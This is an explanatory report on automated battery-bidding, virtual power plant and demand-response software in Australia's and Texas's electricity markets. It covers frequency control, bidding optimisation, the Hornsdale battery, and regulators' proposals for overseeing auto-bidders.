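# Automatic control software at the edge of the power grid: battery bidding, virtual power plants, demand response and data-centre cooling

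## How a power grid is balanced, and where automatic software now acts

Automatic control software at the edge of the power grid determines when batteries, appliances, car chargers and cooling plant draw or supply power, without a person approving each action. It includes programs that bid large batteries into wholesale markets, platforms that switch thousands of home batteries together, schemes that turn down air conditioners and factories on hot evenings, and controllers that run the chillers in some data centres. Most of these programs follow written rules or solve a stated optimisation problem. Only some contain a learned model, a program whose behaviour its makers fitted to data.

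This report uses "grid edge" loosely to mean equipment that owners, customers or other companies run outside the grid operator's control room. The term usually suggests rooftops, garages and street-level wires. Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia is a large battery on the transmission network, but this report groups it with home batteries because its owner, not the grid operator, chooses the software that runs it. Open Electricity's *Hornsdale Power Reserve* lists it at 150 megawatts (MW), the rate at which it can deliver energy, and 194 megawatt-hours (MWh), the amount it can hold, so it can run at full power for about 1.3 hours.

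### Why supply must match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. Frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, shows how well supply matches consumption. Australia runs at 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) and Texas at 60. In a conventional power station, a heavy rotor turns in step with that cycle. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency falls across the whole grid at nearly the same time. When there is a surplus, the rotors speed up and frequency rises.

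How fast frequency falls depends on the size of the shortfall and on how much spinning mass the grid has. If f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall in megawatts and E the kinetic energy of all the rotors in megawatt-seconds, frequency starts to fall at f₀ × ΔP ÷ 2E hertz per second. If a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of rotating energy suddenly loses a 500 MW generator, frequency drops by 0.125 Hz in the first second and, without correction, would reach 49 Hz after about eight seconds. At roughly that frequency, relays on the Australian mainland begin to cut off customers automatically to save the rest of the system. Solar farms and batteries have no rotor, so as they replace coal and gas plants, E tends to shrink and the same loss makes frequency fall faster.

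No control-room operator can diagnose a fault and respond in eight seconds, so automatic control is nearly as old as the grid. The newer automatic control at the grid edge differs in who runs it and what it is for.

### The layers of control

The fastest correction needs no outside signal. A generator or battery measures frequency at its own terminals and adjusts its output in proportion to the error, a rule engineers call droop. With a 5% droop setting, a frequency error of 5% would change a unit's output by its full rating. If frequency falls by 0.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid, the error is 1%, so the unit raises its output by a fifth of its rating, or 20 MW for a 100 MW unit. A steam turbine needs several seconds to deliver that increase, while a battery's power electronics can deliver it in well under a second.

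Droop stops the fall but leaves frequency slightly off target, and only spare capacity can bring it back. Operators pay companies to hold that capacity ready. In the National Electricity Market (NEM) of eastern and southern Australia, this reserve is called frequency control ancillary services (FCAS). The market operator, AEMO, sends some units a new output target every few seconds to correct small frequency errors. It also buys reserve against the sudden loss of a generator or a large customer, in products that must respond within one second, six seconds, sixty seconds or five minutes.

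ERCOT, which operates the grid and wholesale market serving most of Texas, buys five reserve products. Their day-ahead cost was $12.03 million in June 2026, when the grid generated 47,277 gigawatt-hours, according to ERCOT's operational overview for that month (ERCOT, 2026). That is about 25 cents per megawatt-hour, so balancing reserve is cheap in a quiet month. Texas is nevertheless adding another product, for hours when demand exceeds the forecast or wind and solar fall short. The state's utility commission approved it in July, according to the *ERCOT Monthly* newsletter (ERCOT, 2026).

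Over minutes, a market calculation balances supply and demand. A consultation paper on bidding rules from Australia's energy regulator (AER, 2026) describes the process there. Each participant offers its capacity for every five-minute interval in ten price bands, and AEMO accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets forecast demand. Participants may change their offers, or "rebid", until shortly before the interval begins. AEMO then sends each scheduled unit a dispatch instruction, which tells it how much to produce or consume. ERCOT's dispatch program also runs about every five minutes. Both operators use optimisers that look for the cheapest combination of offers that keeps every line within its limits, and no person signs off each run.

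Human operators mostly work outside these automatic systems. They order plants to start, declare emergencies and, as a last resort, cut power to customers. In June 2026 ERCOT instructed 26 units to run for a total of 436 unit-hours, two-thirds of them to cover a possible shortage of capacity and the rest to relieve congested lines. ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) treats spare capacity below 2,500 MW as a sign that an emergency alert is likely, and below 1,500 MW as a sign that the control room may have to order outages. It puts the chance of an alert at 3.4% for the riskiest evening hour of November's peak day. Operators also correct the software by hand, and ERCOT's January operations report (2026) has a separate heading for manual overrides in congestion management.

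Automatic layers depend on settings supplied by people and other programs. ERCOT found that, from 29 April to 19 May 2026, its system had a ramp rate of zero for certain large customers who sell reserve. Ramp rate is the speed at which a unit can change its output or consumption, and the zero setting prevented these customers from winning any awards for one of the five products. The fault did not involve machine learning or complicated mathematics.

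### Who controls what

The grid operator balances the whole system but generally owns neither the plants nor the wires. A distribution network company owns the local poles, cables and transformers, and looks out for problems that don't show up in the system-wide balance, such as an overloaded transformer at the end of one street. The asset owner may be an investor with a large battery or a household with a small one. An aggregator is a company that controls many small devices together and sells their combined response. Devices that act together like one power station are usually called a virtual power plant (VPP). The software supplier writes the control program and often runs it as a service.

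One firm can hold several of these roles. Tesla built Hornsdale for another company to own, and it also sells battery-bidding software and home batteries. The needs of different roles can also conflict. An aggregator that discharges every battery in a suburb to sell at a high wholesale price may help AEMO while overloading the local network.

### Software that advises and software that acts

ERCOT bases its orders for extra plants to start on a computer study, which is advisory because an operator can remove any unit it recommends. The five-minute dispatch program, by contrast, repeatedly measures, calculates and sends its own instructions, which makes it a closed loop.

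Several arrangements fall between those two. A bidding program might prepare an offer and wait for a trader to release it, or submit the offer and let the trader change it. A supplier might also send offers straight to AEMO without the battery's owner being able to check or adjust them, an arrangement the AER considers "high risk". The AER reports that batteries often submit numerous rebids within a single five-minute interval, and only the last one before the deadline counts. At that speed, a trader with the right to review every rebid is in practice supervising the program's settings rather than its bids.

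A control program can use fixed rules, an optimiser or a learned model, whether or not a person checks its decisions. Under a fixed rule, a home battery charges whenever the solar panels produce more than the house is using and discharges after sunset. An optimiser would instead use the electricity tariff, the battery's size and a forecast of sunshine and consumption to compute the schedule with the lowest bill for the next day, and recompute it as the forecast changes. A learned model could supply that forecast from past data, or it could turn measurements directly into commands to charge or discharge, without an explicit schedule. Commercial products often combine the three, for example by feeding a learned forecast to an optimiser and limiting its commands with fixed rules that protect the equipment.

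The AER distinguishes "auto-bidding", which follows a pre-defined set of instructions, from AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Optimisers don't fit neatly into either category, because people wrote the method but not the individual decisions. The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. An investigator can read a rule, and can re-run an optimiser with the inputs it had at the time. Re-running a learned model shows what it did but often not why, so the investigator has to test it across many cases. The AER says rule-based programs are already common for keeping bids in line with what a plant can physically do, and it expects machine learning to spread mainly in bidding for commercial advantage.

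### Authority

A program's authority, meaning what it may do on its own, is a better guide to how much it can do than its sophistication. A two-line rule can control thousands of megawatts, far more than an elaborate neural network that runs one chiller. Authority has four parts: how much power the software moves, how fast it moves it, who can override it, and who is responsible for the result.

A single home battery can move perhaps 5 kilowatts in less than a second. The householder can switch it off, and pays the bill if it operates badly. An aggregator with 50,000 of these batteries can move 250 megawatts at the same speed, more than the Hornsdale battery can. Each householder can still withdraw one battery, but only the aggregator's staff can stop the whole fleet. It is also harder to trace who is accountable, since the fault might lie with the aggregator, the software supplier or the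 battery maker.

For wholesale bids, the AER proposed in March 2026 to state that a breach caused by bidding software is still a breach by the market participant, even if another company supplied the software, and that the supplier may also be liable. It also raised the idea of requiring participants to be able to suspend, limit or amend the software at any time. These measures address accountability and override but do not limit how much power the software can control.

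### How much equipment there is

AEMO's *Renewables, batteries continue to reshape energy markets* (2026) reports that grid-scale battery capacity in the NEM more than doubled in a year, exceeding 9 gigawatts (GW, or thousand MW) by the end of June 2026. Average demand that quarter was 21,700 MW, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026), so a fully charged fleet could briefly meet about two-fifths of it. The batteries that began commissioning over the year can run at full power for about 2.7 hours, based on totals in Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (2026). Growth has continued, and in November Vorrath's *Big batteries to boost reliability over summer, says AEMO* (2026) reported that more than 6 GW of added big batteries would support Australia's grids over the coming summer.

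Texas has more, but the total depends on which batteries are counted. ERCOT lists 20,966 MW for November 2026, including units approved to connect but not yet in full commercial operation. Modo Energy's *BESS buildout crosses 15 GW in ERCOT in Q1 2026* (2026) counted only batteries in commercial operation and found just over 15 GW at the end of March. Installed capacity also overstates what batteries can deliver on a given evening, because they run down. ERCOT expects 7,854 MW from the 20,966 MW during November's riskiest hour. As of Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026), the most that Texan batteries had delivered at once was 11,980 MW on 22 July, the day demand reached a record 91,308 MW.

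A federal rebate has driven growth in Australia's home batteries. By mid-May, more than 400,000 subsidised systems, with 11.4 gigawatt-hours of usable capacity, were in place or awaiting validation, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *record battery and solar growth reshaping energy grid* (2026). Buyers rushed to beat a cut in the rebate on 1 May. The regulator's *Consumer energy resources* (2026) records 78,000 approved installations for April, compared with a monthly average of 40,000 over the scheme's first nine months.

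Most of these batteries operate without outside control. Renew Economy's *Passive home batteries deliver “enormous benefits” to the grid, says AEMO* (2026) reports that around 600,000 homes have batteries, and only about 10% of those households are in a VPP. The rest mostly store their own solar power, or charge during free-power periods, and use the energy later. Even so, in the first quarter of 2026 homes with batteries each drew nearly a kilowatt less from the grid during the evening peak, a total reduction of almost 600 MW, comparable to the output of a large generating unit. Daniel Westerman, AEMO's chief executive, said the operator would not have pointed to such an impact a year earlier.

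Flexible load (customers who have agreed to cut consumption when asked) is harder to add up. For that same November hour, ERCOT counts about 1,880 MW of customer load enrolled in its reserve products. It leaves out cryptocurrency miners who may shut down on their own when prices rise, because it cannot dispatch or control them. Small devices have a separate pilot scheme, and ERCOT raised its cap from 200 MW to 500 MW in March as enrolment approached the old limit (*Updates to ADER Pilot Participation Limits*, 2026). ERCOT expects technical and participation problems to hold the pilot back (*Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, 2026).

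These figures are all totals of equipment. The share that runs in a closed loop is much less clear, and in March 2026 the AER was still asking whether rebids made by auto-bidders should be tagged as such.

### Whether the stakes are lower

One reason to treat these deployments as less dangerous than control of the transmission network is their size. One wrong switching operation on a transmission line can overload neighbouring lines, whose protection then disconnects them in turn, and a whole region can lose power within minutes. A home battery that discharges at the wrong hour costs its owner a few cents. Even a large battery is one unit among hundreds, and operators already hold reserve against the sudden loss of a big generator. Dispatch is a further safeguard, because a bad bid loses the owner money but the dispatch program still keeps flows within the limits of the lines.

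That reasoning is sound for one device, or for many that fail independently, but weaker for devices that fail together. Reserve that covers the loss of the largest generator also covers one battery with a software fault, but it may not cover forty batteries running the same faulty software. At 5 kilowatts each, the Australian homes now in VPPs could together shift the balance of supply and demand by about 300 MW, which the NEM can absorb. If 600,000 homes responded to one signal, the shift would be 3,000 MW.

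Texas has already measured a related risk from data centres and other large computing loads. These sites can disconnect themselves when the grid's voltage dips, and a sudden loss of demand upsets the balance as a loss of supply does, but in the opposite direction. ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3,200 MW during a single fault. None of the groups is yet running at a level that would cross ERCOT's risk threshold, but they could if every approved site grew to its full size. In July 2026 the utility commission approved a standard that requires large computing loads to stay connected through such disturbances. Whether batteries and household devices could add up in the same way depends on how many of them share a program, a setting or a price signal, which the capacity totals don't show.

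## How a battery bidding program decides what to offer

The owner of a gas plant can base the price of its electricity on the cost of gas. A battery burns no fuel and holds a limited amount of energy, so if its owner sells a megawatt-hour (MWh) at five o'clock, that energy isn't available to sell at seven. A bidding program therefore works mainly on estimating how much the later sale would earn.

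*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes much the same loop in the products of several suppliers in the NEM. The program reads the battery's state of charge (the energy stored) and the latest market data, and forecasts prices for energy and frequency reserve. It then computes the most profitable schedule of charging, discharging and reserve that fits the owner's limits and preferences. It converts the schedule into a bid and submits it to AEMO, whose dispatch program compares it with the other bids. The battery follows the resulting instruction, which changes its state of charge, and the loop starts again.

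*Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025) describes AEMO's two free price forecasts. One covers the next hour and updates every five minutes. The other updates every half hour and runs to the end of the next market day, up to 40 hours ahead. Suppliers of bidding software add their own forecasts. Tesla's *Autobidder* page, for example, lists forecasts of prices, consumption and generation.

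### The calculation

A simple version of the problem divides the coming day into intervals of h hours, where h is one-twelfth for a five-minute interval. In interval t the battery discharges at dₜ megawatts or charges at cₜ, and holds rₜ megawatts ready to raise frequency. The forecast energy price is pₜ, and the reserve price is qₜ for each megawatt held ready for an hour. Discharging one MWh causes w dollars of wear. The program chooses d, c and r to maximise

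Σ h × [pₜ(dₜ − cₜ) + qₜrₜ − w dₜ] + V(S at the end)

where S is stored energy and V is the value of whatever remains in the battery when the schedule ends. Four limits apply:

- Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + h(ηcₜ − dₜ), where η is the share of energy that survives being stored
- 0 ≤ Sₜ ≤ E, the battery's energy capacity
- dₜ and cₜ cannot exceed P, the battery's power rating, and neither can dₜ − cₜ + rₜ
- Sₜ₊₁ ≥ τrₜ, where τ is the number of hours for which the battery must be able to sustain its reserve

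Losses and wear set a minimum gap between buying and selling prices. If round-trip efficiency is 85% and wear costs $10 per MWh, energy bought at $50 per MWh is profitable only if it sells for more than about $69. Energy and reserve share the battery's power limit, so a 100 MW battery that discharges at 70 MW has 30 MW left to sell as raise reserve.

Commercial programs solve a larger version of this problem, with ten reserve products instead of one, the battery warranty's limits on cycling, and any capacity the owner has promised under contract. They may also have to allow for the battery's effect on prices. The formula treats the price pₜ as given, but a big battery that sells into a tight market pushes the price down, and an optimiser that ignores this will sell too much at once.

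The program carries out only the first step of its schedule, then moves the window forward and solves again with new data. Engineers call this a rolling or receding horizon. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (2026) sets up such a program for a battery that trades in a day-ahead energy market and a frequency reserve market. The program revises the battery's dispatch every hour and bids whenever an auction opens.

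A planning window of about two days seems to be long enough. *Impact of distribution fees on BESS scheduling and profitability* (2026) found that it captured most of the gain from buying low and selling high, even when the optimiser had every future price. With imperfect forecasts, looking further ahead sometimes reduced the battery's value. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) lengthens the window until revenue levels off if the optimiser has the true prices, or until revenue peaks and begins to fall if it has only forecasts. Revenue probably falls because distant forecasts are poor, so the optimiser holds energy back for high prices that don't occur.

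### What a stored megawatt-hour is worth

Suppose a battery holds one MWh at 5 p.m. and the price is $300. The program forecasts a 10% chance that the price at 7 p.m. will be $2,000 and a 90% chance that it will be $150. Waiting is worth 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 150 = $335 on average, so the program does not sell. Five minutes later, a new forecast cuts the chance of the high price to 2%. Waiting is now worth 0.02 × 2,000 + 0.98 × 150 = $187 on average, so the program sells, even though the current price and the battery's charge are the same as before.

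That $335 or $187 is the opportunity cost of the stored energy, and it plays the same role as fuel cost for a gas plant. Wear doesn't affect this comparison because the energy leaves the battery either way. The decision changes when the chance of a spike is about 8%, and it is hard to forecast a rare event precisely enough to tell which side of that threshold the chance falls on.

The example also assumes that the battery can't recharge before seven and that its owner cares only about average revenue. If the battery could recharge at $60, replacing the MWh would cost about $71 after losses, plus the wear of an extra cycle. The program should then sell at $300, refill, and still have energy for the possible spike. An owner with a loan payment due might prefer a certain $300 to a gamble that averages $335.

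The value of one more MWh falls as the battery fills, because the battery can sell only a limited amount during a price spike. At its full 150 MW, Hornsdale would sell about 75 MWh in a half-hour spike. If it started with a full 194 MWh, it could not sell the rest while the price was high, so the program should sell that part at $300 straight away.

To calculate these values, an optimiser can work backward from the end of the day with what mathematicians call a Bellman equation:

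Vₜ(S) = max { profit in interval t + expected Vₜ₊₁(S′) }

Here S′ is the energy left after the chosen action. The slope of Vₜ₊₁ is the value of keeping one more MWh, and the battery should discharge when the price minus the cost of wear exceeds that value. Eschenbaum estimated such values for batteries in the NEM to judge whether the bids made sense for the batteries' owners.

### Turning the schedule into ten price bands

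The program has to express its plan in the NEM's ten price bands, because AEMO does not accept a schedule or a value function. A battery has one set of ten bands for discharging and another for charging, and a bid covers the 288 five-minute intervals from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. the next day. The participant must lodge the prices by 12:30 p.m. on the day before, after which only the quantities and some technical details can change. A rebid therefore moves megawatts between the prices already lodged.

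Suppose two of the fixed prices in the example are $200 and $350. While the stored energy is worth $335, the program offers it in the $350 band, so AEMO doesn't dispatch it at a market price of $300. When the value drops to $187, the program moves the energy to the $200 band and AEMO dispatches it. The owner still receives $300, because every accepted seller in a region gets the same price, set by the most expensive offer needed.

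This pricing rule lets a program make sure of a sale by bidding well below the price it expects. Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) reports that most batteries shift capacity into lower price bands shortly before dispatch to do this. Bidding at that point involves much less guesswork, because AEMO's five-minute forecasts are fairly accurate in the last 15 minutes.

Forecast changes are only one cause of rebids. The AER attributes battery rebids more to changes in state of charge than to commercial and technical factors. State of charge is hard to predict partly because a battery selling regulation reserve follows AEMO's signals up and down every few seconds, and its owner can't know in advance how much energy this will use. Fluence sells Mosaic, a competitor to Tesla's Autobidder, and its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026)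 says a trader's change to a setting often triggers a rebid, which the software then writes and submits.

Daily energy bids in the NEM rose from 5,000 in 2021 to 30,000 in 2025, by Modo Energy's count, and batteries drove the increase. Each rebid must include a reason. The share of available revenue a battery captured depended on the accuracy of its forecasts, not on how often it rebid. Batteries using the same auto-bidder also had very different results.

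### Autobidder at Hornsdale

Hornsdale opened in November 2017 with 100 MW of power and 129 MWh of storage. Tesla supplied it, and Neoen, a French renewable energy company, owned and operated it. RenewEconomy reported that the battery had operated through an auto-bidder developed by Tesla. An older version of Tesla's *Autobidder* page presents Hornsdale as a success for the product but gives no start date.

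Neoen could trade only part of the battery because the South Australian government reserved 70 MW and 10 MWh for protecting the grid, according to Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 1 Technical and Market Impact Case Study*. That left Neoen with 30 MW and 119 MWh for the market. In the optimisation problem, the reservation lowers the power limit for trading and sets a minimum for stored energy. The battery could run for little more than an hour at full power, but for about four hours at the 30 MW available for trading. The government paid about $4 million a year for this reservation, according to RenewEconomy. An expansion in 2020 brought the battery to its present size.

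Tesla (2026) told the AER that, within such limits, the owner of a battery running Autobidder sets price thresholds, bounds on state of charge and priorities among competing objectives, and it described the software as "firmly under human control". Neoen (2026) likewise told the AER that, in bidding systems in general, people define and change the objectives and constraints, while the systems optimise, check and submit the bids. At other times the same tools may only fill in minor technical fields on a bid that a person wrote, so Neoen sees no clear line between manual and automatic bidding.

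Eschenbaum is more doubtful about how much control owners have over individual bids. The calculation is so complex, and the intervals so short, that owners probably seldom override the software. Eschenbaum infers this from the nature of the task rather than from a count of overrides. Tesla says its customers' audit logs show when a person intervened, so owners could settle the question by releasing them. The two accounts are compatible, because a trader can decide how much risk to take and still have no practical way to review a bid before the next one replaces it.

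### How much of the program is learned

Tesla's public descriptions suggest that *Autobidder* uses learned models for at least some of its forecasts and an optimiser to choose the trades. The older *Autobidder* page mentions classical statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation, and says the program trades using "a numerical optimisation model" whose parameters a human operator sets and adjusts. The current page says a team of machine learning and optimisation engineers oversees performance. Tesla also lists "smart bidding" among the program's functions, but has not disclosed whether that part is learned.

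The AER distinguishes auto-bidding from AI systems but allows for this arrangement, noting that an AI system's output may influence an auto-bidder. In the worked example, a learned model might supply the 10% estimate and the optimiser would do the arithmetic. If the model's estimate falls to 2%, the battery sells, even though nobody has changed a rule or a setting.

Tesla says bidding software can set out the reasoning behind a rebid. That is credible for the optimising step, but there may be no simple reason why a learned forecast put the chance of a price spike at 10% rather than 2%.

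### What the inverters do without a bid

Much of Hornsdale's reputation comes from its speed, which doesn't depend on the bidding program. The inverters, the electronics that connect the battery to the grid, apply the droop rule on their own and respond to a fall in frequency in about a tenth of a second. A separate emergency signal from ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, could make the original battery discharge up to 100 MW in less than 150 milliseconds. Bids determine how much reserve the owner sells and at what price.

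The two systems worked on different timescales on 16 November 2019, when a communications fault cut South Australia off from the rest of the NEM just after 6 p.m. and left the state with too much generation. According to Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 2 Technical and Market Impact Case Study*, the battery switched from discharging 8 MW to charging at up to 56 MW, in line with its droop setting. Bids mattered a great deal during the nearly five hours of separation, because South Australia had to buy all its reserve from the few suppliers inside the state. Prices for one reserve product reached $14,700.

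The inverters' settings affect what the bidding program can sell. In a later trial, engineers narrowed the band around 50 Hz in which the battery makes no correction, from 0.15 Hz either side to 0.015 Hz. Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Expansion Project* (2023), which Neoen commissioned, reports that this raised the reserve Neoen could register from 61 to 85 MW without new equipment. The study also covers an upgrade that makes the inverters respond to how fast frequency is changing, as a spinning rotor does. If the bids assume a response the inverters can't give, the owner sells reserve it can't deliver, as happened at Hornsdale in 2019.

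### What Hornsdale earned, and how it set prices

Most of the early revenue came from frequency reserve rather than from the daily cycle of buying low and selling high. Reserve had been expensive in South Australia because AEMO required 35 MW of regulation reserve from within the state whenever there was a risk of separation from Victoria's grid, and the few local suppliers could charge high prices. Aurecon estimated the extra cost at nearly $40 million in each of 2016 and 2017.

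Hornsdale ended that shortage. Aurecon estimated that in 2019 the battery reduced reserve costs across the NEM by about $116 million. It removed Hornsdale's bids from the record, filled the gap with the next cheapest offers, left all other bids unchanged and recalculated the price. Aurecon acknowledged that other generators would probably have changed their offers without the battery, so the true saving was probably smaller.

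Neoen's storage revenue, nearly all of it from Hornsdale, rose 14% to €20.5 million in 2019 and reached €32.7 million in 2020. Neoen (2021) attributed the 2020 increase mainly to an exceptional event. A tornado had brought down the main link to Victoria, and South Australia ran on its own for 18 days, according to pv magazine Australia's *Australian assets prove pivotal for Neoen's strong 2020 results* (2021). RenewEconomy judged that the battery had by then earned enough to pay for itself.

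The high revenue from reserve did not last. By the last quarter of 2020, Neoen's storage revenue had fallen to €5.5 million, from €6.9 million a year earlier. RenewEconomy's *Neoen's Tesla big battery just got bigger, but its earnings shrank* linked the fall to competition from new batteries. By Aurecon's figures, total spending on frequency reserve in the NEM still rose to $438 million in 2021, then dropped to $132 million for the first ten months of 2023. Hornsdale's share averaged around 10%, which would be worth about $44 million in 2021 and $13 million in those ten months.

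The Hornsdale battery had begun to set energy prices within a few months of opening. RenewEconomy's *Tesla big battery setting market prices, including at $14,200 cap* reported in early 2018 that AEMO had named it as one of the units that set South Australia's price at the legal maximum. The battery was already offering all its capacity above 30 MW at that price, and shortly before 2 p.m. on the day it helped set the maximum, it raised its offer for the first 30 MW to the same level.

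According to an update to the article, the government contract required Neoen to offer the reserved capacity at the cap to keep it out of the ordinary market. That is an innocent explanation for the 70 MW, but not obviously for Neoen's own 30 MW. An owner could offer energy at the cap to save a scarce supply for the most valuable interval, or to hold back supply and push up the price. The bid looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would need an estimate of what the stored energy was worth at that moment to tell them apart.

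### How much revenue forecasts lose

Hornsdale's earnings are a poor measure of how good its software was, because a tornado and a shortage of competitors account for so much of them. Suppliers' claims are not much more help. According to RenewEconomy, an executive at AMS, a competing software company, said algorithms could raise a battery's revenue about fivefold compared with a human trader. Tesla says sites using Autobidder consistently rank in the top quarter of their markets, but a ranking doesn't show how much more money all the sites could have made.

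A better yardstick is perfect foresight, the revenue the same battery would have earned if its optimiser had known every price in advance. No real program can reach it, but the gap measures the revenue lost to forecast error. In *Balance of Power*, Prakash found that forecast errors reduced revenue by between 6% and about 50% for a battery in the NEM that planned its energy trades around AEMO's published forecasts. The result shows how much a better forecast can be worth, but it doesn't measure the performance of Autobidder or Mosaic, which have their own forecasts and also sell reserve.

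*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) checked the price forecasts that AEMO made at midnight for the following day throughout 2021. Most were close, but a few missed by so much that the mean error was about $224 per MWh, while the median was about $18. Those few matter most to a battery, because an hour at several thousand dollars per MWh can earn more than weeks of ordinary trading.

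A program can lose money by selling too early or too late. It may sell at $300 and leave the battery empty when the price reaches $2,000, or wait for a spike that never comes and sell overnight for very little. AEMO's forecasts make both mistakes more likely because they give a single price with no range around it. In the earlier example, a program that relied on a forecast of $150 would always sell at $300, while one that relied on a forecast of $2,000 would always wait. The right decision depends on the 10% probability, which a single-price forecast leaves out, so a supplier has to estimate it separately.

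Each frequency correction charges or discharges the battery, so the more reserve a program sells, the harder it is to predict how full the battery will be later. The program therefore has to keep some energy stored and some space empty, and can't use either for trading.

Prakash also found that large errors in AEMO's forecasts were becoming more frequent and more severe, and investigated whether rebidding was a cause. AEMO calculates the forecasts from the bids it holds. When it forecasts a high price for an evening hour, batteries may move energy into that hour, which lowers the next forecast price. Some then move the energy away again. Prakash recommended that AEMO run its forecasts more often, and that policy-makers consider whether tighter limits on bidding would prevent sudden swings.

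## Rules for automated bids in Australia and Texas

In both Australia and Texas, software can submit a battery's bids without a person approving each one. Australia's rules make the company behind a bid responsible for its honesty and for explaining any change to it. Texas relies more on the grid operator's program, which since December 2025 has checked that a battery holds enough energy for what it sells and has divided the battery's capacity between energy and reserve.

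### What a rebid may change

A rebid in the NEM can move capacity between the ten fixed prices and change technical limits, such as the ramp rate. Participants can rebid until gate closure, the deadline just before each five-minute interval.

A generator's owner can use a technical limit to keep selling power when a line is close to overload and AEMO's dispatch program needs to reduce the generator's output. If the owner rebids the downward ramp rate as zero, the program can't reduce that unit and has to cut another. The AER accepts a zero rate only where the plant physically can't change output faster or where doing so would be unsafe, and it is concerned that some owners use the setting to protect revenue. Tesla asked for an explicit ban because it thinks the AER's current guideline is ambiguous.

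The National Electricity Rules prohibit false or misleading bids and rebids. A bid counts as a statement that the participant will stand by it unless the relevant conditions change. It is misleading if, when making it, the participant did not genuinely intend to honour it or had no reasonable basis for expecting to. Participants must give a brief, specific reason for each rebid. For rebids close to dispatch, which include many battery rebids, they must also keep a record, made at the time, of what changed and why they responded.

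These tests suit a human trader better than an optimiser. A program has no intentions, so an investigator would have to look at the settings people gave it and at how it usually behaves. The battery in the earlier example moved its energy from the $350 band to the $200 band when the forecast chance of a price spike fell, and a new forecast is a change in conditions. It would be harder to defend a program that offered its capacity at high prices every morning and moved it to lower price bands in the last few minutes regardless of the forecasts, because its owner would know from experience that the early offers never stood.

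### Why rebids multiplied

Until October 2021 the NEM dispatched generators every five minutes but paid them the average price over half an hour. If the price was $15,000 per MWh in one interval and $50 in the other five, everyone who generated in that half hour received about $2,540 per MWh. A battery that discharged only during the spike earned about a sixth of the spike price, and a slow plant that started afterwards earned the same amount per MWh. Under five-minute settlement, each interval is paid at its own price, so the battery gets $15,000 and the late plant gets $50. A rebid that affects a single interval can therefore be worth a great deal.

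The growth of the battery fleet makes it hard to tell how this change affected the number of rebids. McArdle (2025), in *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'*, recalled a post from 26 October 2021 showing that bid volumes had already "exploded upwards". That was less than four weeks after the new settlement began, so part of the rise probably came before it. McArdle, whose company sells electricity-market software, added that volumes had kept growing. Modo Energy counted a sixfold increase in daily energy bids between 2021 and 2025, a period that includes both the settlement change and the rapid growth in batteries.

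The AER now attributes "the vast majority" of rebids from renewable and battery plants to auto-bidding, but it gave no count for each technology in its 2026 consultation paper or in the guidance that followed. AEMO publishes the bids, so analysts can sort them by type of plant, but they can't see whether a person or a program made each one.

### The AER's proposals and the replies

In March 2026 the AER proposed closing that gap by labelling automated rebids. Every rebid already carries a category code, and participants would add the letters AB to the code if an auto-bidder made the rebid. P-AB would mean an automated rebid caused by a change at the plant, and A-AB would mean one caused by a new AEMO forecast or dispatch result.

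Its other ideas went further and would require participants to certify, test, govern and keep records of each bidding model, certify it again after material changes, and be able to suspend or limit it at any time. Participants would also need enough staff and technical resources to prevent manipulation and avoid harming the market's efficiency. The guideline under review only explains how the AER enforces existing rules, so these duties would probably need a rule change from the AEMC.

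Tesla and Neoen both opposed the tag, for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Tesla argued that the volume and type of bids already make auto-bidders easy to identify, in which case the tag would be easy to apply but add little. Neoen sees no clear line between manual and automatic bids and told the AER that a yes-or-no label could mislead. If Neoen is right, the AER would first have to define how much human input makes a bid manual.

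Tesla said that certifying a new software release as safe would mean modelling every possible market outcome, which no participant has the computing power to do. It also said AEMO's bidding portal already enforces strict checks, but those checks cover a bid's format, and a correctly formatted bid can still be misleading. The AER had not asked for exhaustive modelling, and a limited set of standard tests would need much less computing power. Tesla's stronger objection is that waiting for certification could delay an urgent bug fix. How serious that is would depend on what the AER counts as a material change.

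Neoen found the ability to suspend software "particularly concerning", because it considers these tools necessary for running a portfolio across several regions and markets. The AER's proposal would only require owners to be able to stop a program. Still, Neoen's reaction suggests that an owner who switched off its software couldn't easily trade by hand. Tesla similarly said that batteries need algorithmic bidding just to comply with the rules, because their charge can change unexpectedly. A realistic override may therefore be a simple fallback, such as a fixed bid or taking the battery out of the market.

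The two companies also disagreed about limiting rebids. Tesla suggested allowing one automated rebid per five-minute interval, with people making any further corrections and labelling them as errors. Neoen wanted no limit because equipment can fail or delayed data can arrive within the same interval. Tesla also asked the AER to explain what risk a high volume of rebids creates, which the consultation paper had left vague.

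The Justice and Equity Centre, a law and policy organisation in Sydney that represents disadvantaged consumers, told the AER that automation only changes how often an older problem occurs. The regulator examines bids individually, so it can't tell a rebid that responds to events from one meant to push up the price. For example, a company that owns a battery and a 400 MW gas plant might hold back 50 MWh from the battery, giving up $15,000 of sales at $300 per MWh. If that raises the price by $100 per MWh for an hour, the gas plant earns an extra $40,000, which wouldn't show up in the battery's bids.

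The centre wanted the AER to have the power to examine a company's whole portfolio and market concentration. It considered the proposed duties too vague to enforce, and thought a tag could help only after the damage was done. The portfolio argument is persuasive, because even a complete log of a battery's decisions would not cover a gas plant owned by the same company.

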